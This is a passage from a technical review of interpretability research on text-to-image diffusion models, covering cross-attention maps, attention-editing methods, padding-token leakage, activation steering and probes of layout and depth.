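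cosine similarity of two words' maps = approximately exp( -1/2 (k_1 - k_2)^T C (k_1 - k_2) )

Here, k_1 and k_2 are the words' vectors, and C depends on the layer's weights and on how the image queries vary. The similarity is 1 when the vectors are equal and falls as they move apart.

The similarity of these vectors did not reliably follow the grammar of the prompt. In prompts like "a black car and a white clock", the vectors for an adjective and its noun were on the whole no more similar than those for the two nouns. This is another reason not to treat overlap as evidence about syntax.

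Changing the adjective in a prompt also supports the claim that adjectives spread. Tang and colleagues started with "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". To keep the layout the same, they reused all the attention maps from the first prompt, as the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt does. The shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey or wooden. Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street behind it.

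The changed word clearly affected more than its noun, although the evidence consists of sample pictures from three sets of prompts. The experiment can't show how far "wooden" would have spread by itself, because it reused the broad map for "rusty". The adjective may also affect the shed through Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where each token can attend to all the tokens before it. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) argues that this mixes earlier words into the vectors of later ones. The vector for "shed" may therefore contain information about "wooden" that the map for "wooden" would not show.

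### What the sum hides

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion has 128 cross-attention heads, so with 30 sampling steps DAAM adds up 3,840 maps for each token. Tang and colleagues found that including every layer and step improved the masks. The sum is therefore good for outlining an object, but it hides differences between heads, layers and steps.

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how the heads differ. They chose 34 concepts, such as animals, colours and materials, and had a language model list ten words for each. They then generated 2,100 varied pictures. At each of the 50 sampling steps, they picked one word per concept and compared the words' keys with the image queries in every head. In each head, the concept with the highest average weight over the picture scored one point. A concept's points across the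 128 heads, rescaled to sum to 128, form its head relevance vector.

A head can score points for "copper" even if the picture contains no copper, so these vectors need a separate test. The researchers generated a picture of a copper object and weakened the heads one after another by multiplying their weights for the prompt's words by -2. The copper look was gone after 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to materials, but remained visible until the 71st when they started with the least relevant. In SDXL, which has 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they weakened the most relevant first, and remained until 711 when they weakened the least relevant first.

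Unlike a DAAM map, this is evidence that particular heads affect particular features of the picture. The intervention is severe because attention weights are never negative in ordinary generation, and multiplying by -2 reverses a head's contribution instead of removing it. Since both orders use the same disruption, the difference between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

The vectors also help when a word has two meanings. Stable Diffusion may draw fruit when a prompt uses "Apple" for the company's devices. Park, Ko and colleagues strengthened the heads for brand logos and weakened those for fruit, for that word only. Human judges assessed ten pictures for each of ten prompts that the model often gets wrong, and the share of misinterpretations fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

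The same group also used the vectors to improve the maps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) averages the maps from only the 30 heads most relevant to a concept. The table gives the mIoU for 100 Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, each of a single animal, measured against reference masks from a segmentation program.

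| tau | All 128 heads (DAAM) | 30 most relevant heads | 30 least relevant heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.90 | 76.98 | 66.54 |
| 0.4 | 75.40 | 77.65 | 61.72 |
| 0.5 | 62.61 | 67.85 | 46.49 |

The gain over DAAM at the best cutoff is only about two points, and it depends on the number of heads. At the same cutoff, 20 heads scored 70.01 and 40 scored 74.12, both below DAAM. The researchers also chose 30 heads using the same benchmark on which they report the gain. The difference between the most and least relevant heads is larger, and it is better evidence that the heads do different things. But the least relevant heads still located the animals moderately well, so information about position is not confined to a few heads.

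Summing attention maps across heads can merge different meanings of one word. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse, and DAAM's summed map for "mouse" covered both. The heads for animals marked only the rodent, while those for electronics marked only the computer mouse.

Mask quality also varies by layer. *Seg4Diff* (2025) examined Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer that processes text and image together, and found that the ninth block alone gave the best masks. Within that block, different heads marked different parts of a bear, such as its ears and legs.

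To see what the sum hides about time, Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept a separate DAAM map for each of 30 steps. They measured how widely each map was spread with its entropy:

H = - sum over positions i of p(i) log p(i)

p(i) is the share of the word's attention at position i. On a 64 by 64 grid, attention spread evenly over all 4,096 positions has an entropy of about 8.3, and attention spread evenly over a quarter of them has an entropy of about 6.9. The researchers also measured how much the map changed from one step to the next. To compare two words, they displayed the smaller of the two weights at each position, which shows shared territory, and the difference between the weights, which shows where each word dominates.

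They applied these measures to 60 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16 starting noises for each. In their example of a bird on a branch, the maps changed most in the early steps and only slightly in the late ones. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late maps for "apple" concentrated on the fruit, while those for "table" spread over the surface below it. DAAM usually sums the maps across steps, which mixes these late maps with earlier ones that were still changing.

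The tool divides every generation into four phases. Xiao and Legrady chose that number for the display and do not present it as a property of diffusion models. In a pilot study with eight people, most rated the timeline useful. The researchers warn that users may mistake the maps for proof that a word caused part of a picture.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

DAAM can map only the words in the prompt. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, removed this restriction for UNets. As *BiasMap* (2025) summarises the method, the image queries come from the original generation, while the keys come from a second prompt that contains the new word:

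map = sum over layers, heads and steps of enlarged softmax(Q K_new^T / sqrt(d))

If the two prompts are the same, this gives the ordinary DAAM map. The substitution is simple because the keys in a UNet depend only on the text.

In transformers such as FLUX, the text tokens also change from layer to layer as they exchange information with the image. A new word would have to pass through the same layers, but adding it to the prompt would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solve this by making the exchange one-way:

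1. Encode each word of interest, such as "dragon" or "sky", as a separate concept token.
2. At each layer, compute the token's query, key and value with the weights that the model already uses for prompt words.
3. Let the concept tokens draw on the image patches and on one another, but let nothing draw on them. The picture therefore stays exactly the same.
4. Compare the attention outputs, which are the averages of value vectors that the layer produces:

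   score = (output for the patch) · (output for the concept)

5. For each patch, apply a softmax over the concepts, then average the resulting maps over the layers.

The method needs no training. Helbling and colleagues tested it on real photographs with noise added halfway up the noise scale, which worked better than using clean photographs. Each ImageNet-Segmentation photograph has one main object. For PascalVOC, they separated photographs with one labelled class from a set that includes photographs with several classes. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

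| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| DINO attention | 69.44 | 64.33 | not possible |
| FLUX cross-attention | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

The two FLUX rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same model. Using attention outputs instead of attention weights improves the score on ImageNet-Segmentation by 11 points. The score fell to 61.96 when concept tokens could take information only from the image and not from one another. The researchers suspect that this exchange between tokens makes the concepts more distinct.

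Comparisons with DAAM also depend on the model. On ImageNet-Segmentation, DAAM scored 64.56 with SDXL but 47.62 with Stable Diffusion 2, so the method alone cannot explain ConceptAttention's lead over it. The test with several classes is particularly hard for DAAM because each patch is assigned to the word with the highest score, so patches that belong to something else can be assigned to a word with strong attention everywhere.

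All these tests make the task easier by giving the network the names of the classes in the photograph. They measure whether it can locate a dog when given the word "dog", not whether it would identify the dog unprompted.

### Does a good mask show that the word caused the region?

A mask that fits an object well shows that the network contains enough information to locate the object, but not that the word caused the object to appear. ConceptAttention's concept tokens cannot affect the picture, yet their masks fit objects better than the attention weights of ordinary prompt words do. *Seg4Diff* found that even the meaningless padding tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 can mark coherent regions.

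DAAM maps words from the prompt that generated the picture, so their attention weights are more relevant to the question. But DAAM leaves out the value vectors that these weights multiply. A weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

A token may also carry little of its word's meaning, or may carry the meaning of another word. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Follow the Flow* by encoding a full prompt, keeping the vectors of selected tokens, and replacing all the others with padding before generating a picture. Of the three tokens in "pelican" ("pe", "lic" and "an"), only "lic" produced a pelican by itself. One or two tokens were usually enough to convey a word or phrase. When the researchers removed the tokens that had failed this test, 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did.

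A map for "an" might therefore outline the pelican neatly even though removing the token would not visibly change the image. In about 11% of the pairs of words or phrases that Kaplan and colleagues examined, the vector for one also carried information about the other. For the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" alone produced an image of a pool table. These results come mainly from FLUX Schnell, whose text encoder differs from Stable Diffusion's.

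The timing of the attention weights is another problem. Once a hat has begun to appear in the noisy image, the queries at its position may match the key for "hat", whether the hat came from that word, another word or the starting noise. DAAM adds these late weights to the earlier ones, so much of the final map may reflect the network recognising a hat that is already there.

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined attention to words that a prompt mentions but that should not appear as objects in the picture. For example, it compared the prompt "His vest is as green as a cucumber" with one about a man in a green vest who holds a cucumber, using the same starting noise for both. Across many such pairs in FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, a word that was merely mentioned received 83% to 90% as much attention as the same word did when the prompt requested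 the object.

In the cucumber example, the model put a cucumber on the man's head, and the attention for "cucumber" was highest there. With the other prompt, the attention was highest at his hand. In both cases, the attention map matched the cucumber's location in the picture, whether or not the prompt had asked for a cucumber.

Unwanted objects were also more common when the mentioned word received more attention. In FLUX, the share of pictures with this error rose from 44% at the lowest level of attention to 77% at the highest. This correlation doesn't establish that attention causes the error. Attention may help create the cucumber, but a cucumber that has started to form may also attract attention.

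Words such as "no" and "like", which should determine whether the object appears, received only 60% to 76% as much attention per token as ordinary words. That fits the models' frequent failure to generate images that reflect these words, but it does not prove that the words have little influence. The text encoder can pass some of their meaning into the vectors of neighbouring words, and the attention maps for the original words would not show this.

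## What happens to the image when attention is changed

Recorded attention weights cannot show whether attention put the cucumber in the picture or a half-formed cucumber attracted the attention. Researchers therefore change the attention while the model generates a picture and compare the result with an unchanged run from the same starting noise.

### Carrying one prompt's maps into another

Changing the prompt from "lemon cake" to another kind of cake usually changes the whole picture, even with the same starting noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) kept the layout by reusing the cross-attention maps from the first picture. The paper used Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and applied the method only to the stage that draws the picture at 64 by 64 pixels, because that stage mostly determines the composition.

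1. Start two runs from the same noise, one with the old prompt and one with the new prompt.
2. At each sampling step, record the old run's attention weights, M_old, separately for each head.
3. In the new run, replace the weights with M_old but take the value vectors from the new prompt:

   output = M_old V_new

Suppose one position has a weight of 0.6 for "lemon" and 0.3 for "cake". If "pumpkin" replaces "lemon" in the prompt and the old weights are kept, that position takes 60% of its average from the value vector for "pumpkin". Each word in the new prompt contributes its own value vector, at the positions and strengths set by the old weights.

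In the sample pictures, the new cakes kept the shape and position of the lemon cake when its attention maps were reused, but had almost nothing in common with it otherwise. The researchers also reused the attention weights for only the word "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt. The butterfly kept its structure and appearance in new surroundings.

Reusing the maps at every step can constrain the shape too much. When the researchers changed "bicycle" to "car" this way, the model still drew a bicycle. They therefore use M_old only while the noise level is above a cutoff, and after that the new run uses its own maps. This works because the composition forms early in sampling. If the user adds a phrase to the prompt, the shared words keep their old maps and the added words get new ones.

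Hertz and colleagues also multiply one word's attention weights by a number between -2 and 2. Doing this to "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" makes the ball more or less fluffy. This tests more cleanly whether the weights affect the picture, because it uses nothing from a second run.

Transferring whole maps gives a result that is harder to interpret. The old run computes M_old from its own image features, so the maps contain a step-by-step record of where the cake is. Imposing that record on the new run could align the two layouts even if other parts of the network normally set the layout and cross-attention follows it. The experiment shows that the maps can control the layout, but not that they usually determine it. The evidence also consists of sample pictures. Map transfer nevertheless caught on quickly as an editing technique, and the survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes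 control of attention maps as one of the most effective techniques for detailed image generation.

### Which maps carry identity and which carry layout

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, first used probes to test what cross-attention maps contain. They then found that replacing the maps often stops an edit from turning a dog into a rabbit, which should never happen if the maps contained only positions.

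The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures from prompts such as "a red car" and "a dog standing in the park", with ten colours and ten animals. Small two-layer classifiers then learned to identify the colour or animal from an attention map alone. The table averages their accuracy over the five colours and five animals in the main results. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Map given to the classifier | Animals | Colours |
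|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention map for the animal or colour word | 95% | 84% |
| Self-attention map | 50% | 10% |
| Cross-attention map for "car" | not tested | 43% |
| Cross-attention map for "a" | not tested | 10% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that cross-attention maps carry the identity of the object or colour, while self-attention maps carry layout and shape. This would explain why self-attention maps reveal the animal about half the time, since animals have different outlines, whereas a red car and a green car have the same outline.

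The comparison gives cross-attention an advantage, however. The model computes the map for "red" from the key vector for "red", so a classifier may recognise traces of the key without learning anything about the picture. Self-attention maps don't use keys from the prompt. The results for "car" and "a" fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion's text encoder lets each token draw only on earlier ones, so in "a red car" the vector for "car" can contain information about the colour, but the vector for "a" cannot.

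The replacement experiments are better evidence, because they test how the maps affect the picture. With the old run's cross-attention maps in every layer, a dog did not fully become a rabbit and a black car did not turn coral, but both edits worked with the new run's maps. Replacing the self-attention maps in all 16 layers kept the original structure but also blocked the edit. Replacing them only in layers 4 to 14 kept most of the structure and allowed the edit.

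The specialised attention heads described in the previous section suggest why an old cross-attention map might preserve a colour. Together, the maps show where in the image each head used the word and how strongly, and a coral car may need a different balance between heads than a black one. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They used the result to build an editing method that replaces only the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14. They compared it with Prompt-to-Prompt by using CLIP to measure how closely the change in the picture matched the change in the prompt. On 3,321 edits of real car photographs, the new method scored 0.261 and Prompt-to-Prompt scored 0.229. On 1,092 edits of real ImageNet photographs, the difference was smaller, with scores of 0.247 and 0.243. Prompt-to-Prompt often kept a car's original white color or gave a new animal some of the appearance of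 the sheep it replaced.

Liu and colleagues interpret the higher scores as evidence that their method preserves structure, but the measure compares directions of change and does not measure whether the layout stayed the same. The sample pictures are more direct evidence that the method preserves structure. They also show that an edit can keep the layout without any control over the cross-attention maps, so transferring those maps, as Hertz and colleagues did, is only one way to preserve a layout. Cross-attention does not fit a simple division between "what" and "where", because its maps locate objects well and also affect what the model draws there.

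### How colours leak through the end of the prompt

The results for "car" point to a wider problem with mapping words. The word "red" can affect the picture through the vector for "car", but also through tokens that the user never typed. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion adds an end token after the prompt. CLIP's training compares only this token with the image, so the token has to summarise the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then fills the remaining positions with more copies of the end token.

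*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) tested which of these vectors carry the colour. The researchers encoded a prompt such as "blue apple" and the same prompt without the colour, then swapped parts of the two encodings. They always left the vector for "blue" in place.

Replacing only the vector for "apple" usually preserved the colour, while replacing the end token and the padding instead made the picture more realistic but often removed the colour. The colour of an unusually coloured object, such as a blue apple or a black sheep, therefore depends heavily on the tokens at the end, even though the colour word is still available to every cross-attention layer. A red chair stayed red either way, presumably because red is an ordinary colour for a chair.

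The colour information also gets weaker in later padding tokens. Zhuang and colleagues divided the end and padding tokens into three groups and gave the colour information to only one group at a time. The first group was enough to colour the object, while the later groups produced a faint colour or none.

When a prompt has two objects, the padding tokens mix them. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the maps for the two nouns did not overlap, but the maps for the padding tokens covered both objects. The researchers think this causes attribute leakage, in which one object takes on another's colour. If so, the leakage could not be predicted from the noun maps alone.

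Their correction, also called Magnet, leaves the padding alone and changes the vector for each object word:

new vector = old vector + a (wanted colour) - b (other objects' colours)

Each term in brackets is the change that a colour makes to the vector for a noun, averaged over five similar nouns. The strengths a and b depend on how much the encoding of the colour and object drifts along the padding. People judged ten pictures for each of 240 prompts that each named two coloured objects, checking whether the objects appeared and whether those that did had the right colour.

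| Method | Requested objects present | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.8% | 59.1% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 84.6% | 66.2% |
| Magnet | 68.6% | 74.0% |

Magnet improved the colours by 15 points by changing only the word vectors, so these vectors affect colour even though much of the colour information normally reaches the image by another route. Attend-and-Excite adjusts the noisy image during generation until every object word receives enough attention. Its large gain in objects is evidence that low attention to a word can help cause a missing object, and is not always just a result of it. This evidence is indirect, because adjusting the noisy image changes more than the attention weights.

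Leakage is a particular problem when the user wants to edit only some objects in a photograph. In *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024) asked for "a red diamond and a golden apple". To keep the two apart, they encoded each object separately, replaced the end tokens with ones from a prompt without adjectives, and restricted each object's attention to its own region. The apple still had diamond-like decoration. The end tokens contained information about both objects and were not assigned a region, so masking the words' attention did not stop the leakage.

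Blanking the end tokens was not a solution either. When Mun and colleagues replaced them with zeros or with the end tokens of an empty prompt, picture quality and editing accuracy fell sharply. They therefore gave each object its own complete encoding, including its own end tokens, and applied each encoding only inside the object's mask:

output = sum over objects i of (M × mask_i) V_i + (M × background mask) V_base

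M is a single set of attention weights for the whole prompt, and V_i contains the values from object i's separate encoding. V_base supplies the values for everything outside the object masks. Within a region, the weights stay the same but the values they combine change. In the sample edits, this stopped the leakage. The image can therefore change considerably even when the attention map does not.

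### When padding tokens matter

*Padding Tone* (2025) tested padding tokens in six text-to-image models. The text encoder could write meaning into these tokens before generation starts, or the denoiser could do so during generation, and the study separates these two possibilities.

The first intervention tests whether the text encoder puts any of the prompt's meaning in the padding tokens. The researchers encode the full prompt and, separately, a prompt made only of padding. They keep the tokens they want to study from the first encoding and replace the rest with "clean" padding from the second. If an image generated from the prompt's padding alone still resembles the prompt, the encoder must have put some of the meaning there.

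The table compares 5,000 pictures generated for each condition with pictures from the full prompt. It gives the kernel inception distance, a measure of how much two sets of pictures differ statistically.

| Model | Text encoder | Padding tokens only | Prompt tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-UNet | trained | 0.48 | 7.37 |
| LDM | trained | 4.53 | 0.88 |
| FLUX | frozen | 14.52 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 15.74 | 0.01 |
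| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 31.09 | 0.02 |

Padding from the text encoder mattered in LDM, an early latent diffusion model, and LLaMA-UNet, which attaches a language model to a diffusion UNet. In LLaMA-UNet, images generated from the padding alone were closer to the originals than images generated from the prompt tokens alone. In both models, at least part of the text encoder was trained for image generation, so it could learn to store information in padding. The other models used frozen encoders, which could not learn to do this.

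A further test supports this explanation. LLaMA-UNet's language model has a removable set of trained adjustments. As the researchers weakened these adjustments, fewer padding tokens contributed to the picture. The padding closest to the prompt held most of the information. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 0.30 for the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

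The second intervention tests the denoiser. The researchers run the full prompt and the padding-only prompt side by side, and make the same replacements before every attention block at every sampling step. In FLUX, images generated from the prompt's padding scored 0.22 for how well they matched the prompt, compared with 0.10 for clean padding and 0.33 for the full prompt. The padding had therefore picked up information during generation, although it contained almost none at the start.

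FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 update their text tokens from layer to layer, so padding tokens can collect information in one block and pass it back to the image in another. This can't happen in the UNets of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, which never update the text tokens.

FLUX's padding tokens seemed to hold visual qualities more than the main content. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cozy style but did not match the prompt well. Pictures from the prompt tokens alone matched the prompt as well as pictures from the full prompt (0.33) but sometimes lost visual details, so measuring only prompt match would not have revealed the padding's role.

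The finding that Stable Diffusion 2 ignores padding seems to contradict *Magnet*, but the two studies divide the tokens differently. *Magnet* always exchanged the first end token along with at least some of the padding, while *Padding Tone* tested that token separately. Alone, it gave a CLIP score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, close to the 0.33 of the full prompt, so it could account for much of the colour effect in *Magnet*. The studies also used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and neither ran the other's test on the same model.

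### Choices that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" has no word for the person's gender, so no word's attention map can show where the model's choice of gender comes from. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where such choices are easiest to read and change.

One study generated many pictures from the same general prompt and used a separate classifier to label each finished picture, for instance as a man or a woman. For every attention layer and sampling step, the study averaged the activations over all positions and trained a linear probe to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after self-attention layers were generally more accurate than those after cross-attention layers, and both worked best near the middle of the UNet.

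The probe also provides a way to intervene. Its weights define the direction s that best separates the two groups, and the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at two to four selected layers:

new h = h + a s

To balance the results, they chose the direction at random for each batch, with each group equally likely. They measured the remaining imbalance as the distance between the observed and target shares. With two groups and an equal target, this distance is sqrt(2) times the difference between one group's share and one half. For a single prompt, the original model's gender score of 0.564 would mean a split of about 90 to 10.

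| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering after self-attention reduced the gender score to 0.085, equivalent to a split of about 56 to 44. Steering after cross-attention in the same blocks would leave the split at about 76 to 24. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that self-attention determines gender in the image. They suggest that it combines scattered cues in the starting noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into one consistent person.

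Their other results make that conclusion less certain. When they fine-tuned the layers instead of steering them, cross-attention gave the better scores for age and race. In another comparison, DiffLens, an earlier method that steers features in the bottleneck, scored 0.046 for gender and 0.049 for age, both lower than the new method's best-known results of 0.087 and 0.133. Steering a layer can also be an effective way to change an attribute such as gender even if the model normally determines that attribute elsewhere.

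The researchers also argue that the model uses different mechanisms to determine a person's gender depending on whether the prompt specifies it. Probes could distinguish pictures of men generated from the general prompt from those generated from "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, and the equivalent pictures of women with 71% accuracy. But some difference is inevitable, because the prompts put different text into the activations and may also lead to different clothes or poses. Steering directions learned from the two kinds of prompt reduced the gender imbalance almost equally (0.089 and 0.087), which suggests that the mechanisms overlap considerably.

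The choice of layers affects how well steering works. In SDXL, "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. The researchers steered 100 such pictures towards Obama. When they steered the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes, 83% of the pictures showed Obama, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. Steering all 70 changed the rest of the picture much more, with a similarity to the original of 0.779, compared with 0.893 for the best 20. The 51% for random layers is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pictures would have shown Obama without steering.

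Zaleska and colleagues also steered gender in SANA, a diffusion transformer, through 6 of its 20 self-attention layers. In their sample pictures, this kept the background closer to the original than steering through all 20 did.

### Disturbing one region

Steering the average activation changes the whole picture in one direction. *EmerDiff* (Namekata, Sabour et al., 2024) instead modified a small region of one layer and measured which pixels changed. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt, so no text guided the result.

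They first invert a photograph and divide a 16 by 16 grid of cross-attention queries into groups of similar positions. During generation, they add the same number, c, to every feature of a cross-attention layer's output at the positions in one group:

new output = output + c × mask

They do this at one sampling step (noise level 281 out of 1,000), once with c = 10 and once with c = -10. They keep all the attention maps from the original run. The difference between the two finished pictures shows which pixels depend on that region of the layer.

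The changed pixels followed the outline of the related object, even though each grid position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The rest of the picture stayed roughly the same. Because c is the same for every feature, it contains no description of the object, so the network must supply the outline when it turns the coarse change into pixels.

Namekata and colleagues used this to make detailed segmentation masks, repeating the test for every group and assigning each pixel to the group that changed it most. On ADE20K, which has varied scenes and 150 classes, this method scored an mIoU of 33.1, compared with 29.1 for enlarging the coarse groups. The evaluation used labels to compute an average feature vector for each class, so the four-point difference measures how well the outlines fit, not whether the model can name the regions.

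Fixing the attention maps may have helped keep each change inside its object, since self-attention maps indicate which positions belong together. But the mIoU was still 31.8 without fixing them, so this accounts for only part of the gain. The choice of noise level mattered more. The method scored 29.0 at level 1, the last step, which is no better than simple enlargement, and 27.4 at level 881, probably because the details did not yet exist. The masks also missed very small parts, such as animal legs and facial features, which can share a single position on the coarse grid.

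*EmerDiff* provides evidence of a causal link between a region of the UNet's features and an object in the picture. It doesn't show what the features mean, because any sufficiently strong disturbance might reveal the same outline. Varying the strength of the disturbance, c, from 1 to 1,000 changed the mIoU by only half a point.

### Blurring one layer of a transformer

*Seg4Diff*, which found the best word masks in the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 3, also tested whether that block matters for generation. The researchers blurred the attention from image patches to text in one block at a time and regenerated the image. Blurring mixes the weights of neighbouring patches, so each word acts on a less precise region.

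Blurring the blocks with the clearest word masks caused obvious mismatches between the prompt and the picture, while blurring most other blocks changed little. The ninth block also has unusually long value vectors for text relative to those for the image, so the same attention weight can bring in more text information there. This is a good reason, separate from the masks, to expect the block to matter.

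The researchers then used the damaged version to improve the original. As in classifier-free guidance, they compute one noise prediction with normal attention and one with blurred attention, then move further away from the second:

guided noise = normal + s (normal - blurred)

With the right block, this made the sample pictures noticeably better, which suggests that the blur removes something useful rather than just pushing the network into an abnormal state.

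Blurring does not affect all blocks equally, which weakens the comparison between them. It changes a map with sharp boundaries much more than one that is already smooth, so some blocks may appear unimportant only because the blur barely changed their maps. *Seg4Diff* shows the effect of blurring with example pictures but does not report how much each block's output changed. Replacing the text contribution in each block with its average over the picture would be a stronger test.

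### What attention weights can show by themselves

Recorded attention weights can show where the model has drawn an object, but a large weight does not prove that removing it would change the picture. A token with a weight near zero is unlikely to contribute much directly in that layer, unless its value vector is very long, but it could still contribute indirectly through another token.

To find out whether the word "cucumber" put a cucumber on the man's head, a researcher would have to lower the word's attention weights from the first step, starting from the same noise. If the cucumber disappeared and the green vest stayed, the word's attention would be a likely cause. Even if the cucumber remained, the word might still be responsible, because its meaning could have reached the image through the end token or the padding.

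## When objects and layout appear during generation

Lowering the attention to the word "cucumber" halfway through generation may change nothing, because the noisy image may already contain the beginnings of a cucumber. The effect of an intervention depends on what is already fixed in the image. Several groups have therefore examined a model's activations at successive points between pure noise and the finished picture. Some have also made the same edit early, midway and late to see when it stops working.

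### Depth and foreground within five steps

Stable Diffusion draws streets and rooms with consistent depth, although it learned from two-dimensional pictures without depth measurements. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Yida Chen (not the Chen of LOCO Edit), Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested how early depth information appears in the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617, after discarding distorted pictures, flat ones such as comics, and otherwise unsuitable ones. To label the finished pictures, they used one existing program to outline the most prominent object and another to estimate the relative depth of every pixel.

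For each self-attention layer and each step, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on 246 of the pictures and tested it on the other 371. To predict the depth at one grid position, the probe multiplies the activations there by learned weights and adds up the results:

predicted depth = w · activations

The weights are the same at every position. The foreground probe works the same way, with one score for the object and one for the background. The Dice coefficient measures its accuracy. It is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the coefficient is 0.8.

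| Source of the activations | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| UNet, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| UNet, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| UNet with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The foreground probe did almost as well at step 5 as at the end. Probes did poorly on a UNet with random weights, which shows that their accuracy on the trained model was not just due to the large number of activations.

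In a sample picture, the probe outlined the object as early as step 2, when the program that had supplied the outlines could not find it. The depth program failed on another picture until step 11. These comparisons favor the UNet, because both programs are designed for clean pictures but were given noisy ones. The predicted clean image would have been a fairer input. The sampler also added no fresh noise, so the picture depended only on the prompt and the starting noise, and the layout must be present in the noisy image in some form. The probes show that the UNet puts the layout into a simple, linear form within a few steps.

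### Moving the object inside the activations

To test whether the UNet uses this information, Chen and colleagues also changed the activations. They shifted each object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, making five versions per picture. During the first five steps, they paused the UNet at the decoder's self-attention layers and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the frozen probe predicted the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same.

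If the UNet did not use this information, the objects would stay where they were, and their median Dice coefficient with the shifted outlines would be 0.46, the overlap between the original and shifted outlines. After the intervention it was 0.69, so the objects had moved towards their new places. The researchers also shifted the depth maps by changing all the self-attention layers during the first three steps, which reduced the median error against the shifted map from 1.02 to 0.63. Changes late in generation could not move the foreground object.

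This is good causal evidence that the UNet uses its early record of the layout. A random change of the same size would have been a useful control, although it could hardly have moved objects to chosen places. The evidence about depth is weaker, because shifting a depth map sideways also shifts the object, so the result may come from layout alone. A few handmade examples separate depth from layout better. The researchers copied an object into another part of the depth map and gradually increased its distance. A second object appeared in the picture and receded, in some cases becoming blurred or smaller.

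### How a sparse autoencoder takes activations apart

A probe can detect only properties that a researcher has chosen and labelled. Sparse autoencoders produce candidate features without labels, but a person or another program then has to name those features. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*.

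Their input, x, is the change that one attention block makes to the activations at one grid position, a vector of 1,280 numbers. The autoencoder computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x - b)))

reconstruction = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. The vector z has 5,120 entries, of which at most 10 or 20 are nonzero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few of these directions.

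Suppose x is (2, 0, 3), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With two active features, the autoencoder can reconstruct x exactly as twice the first direction plus three times the second. With only one, its best reconstruction is (0, 0, 3), which leaves a squared error of 4.

Training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction. Some features may never become active, so a second, smaller loss trains them to reconstruct the remaining error. Because the activations change during generation, Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps, using 200,000 prompts. They did this for the bottleneck and one block on either side of it.

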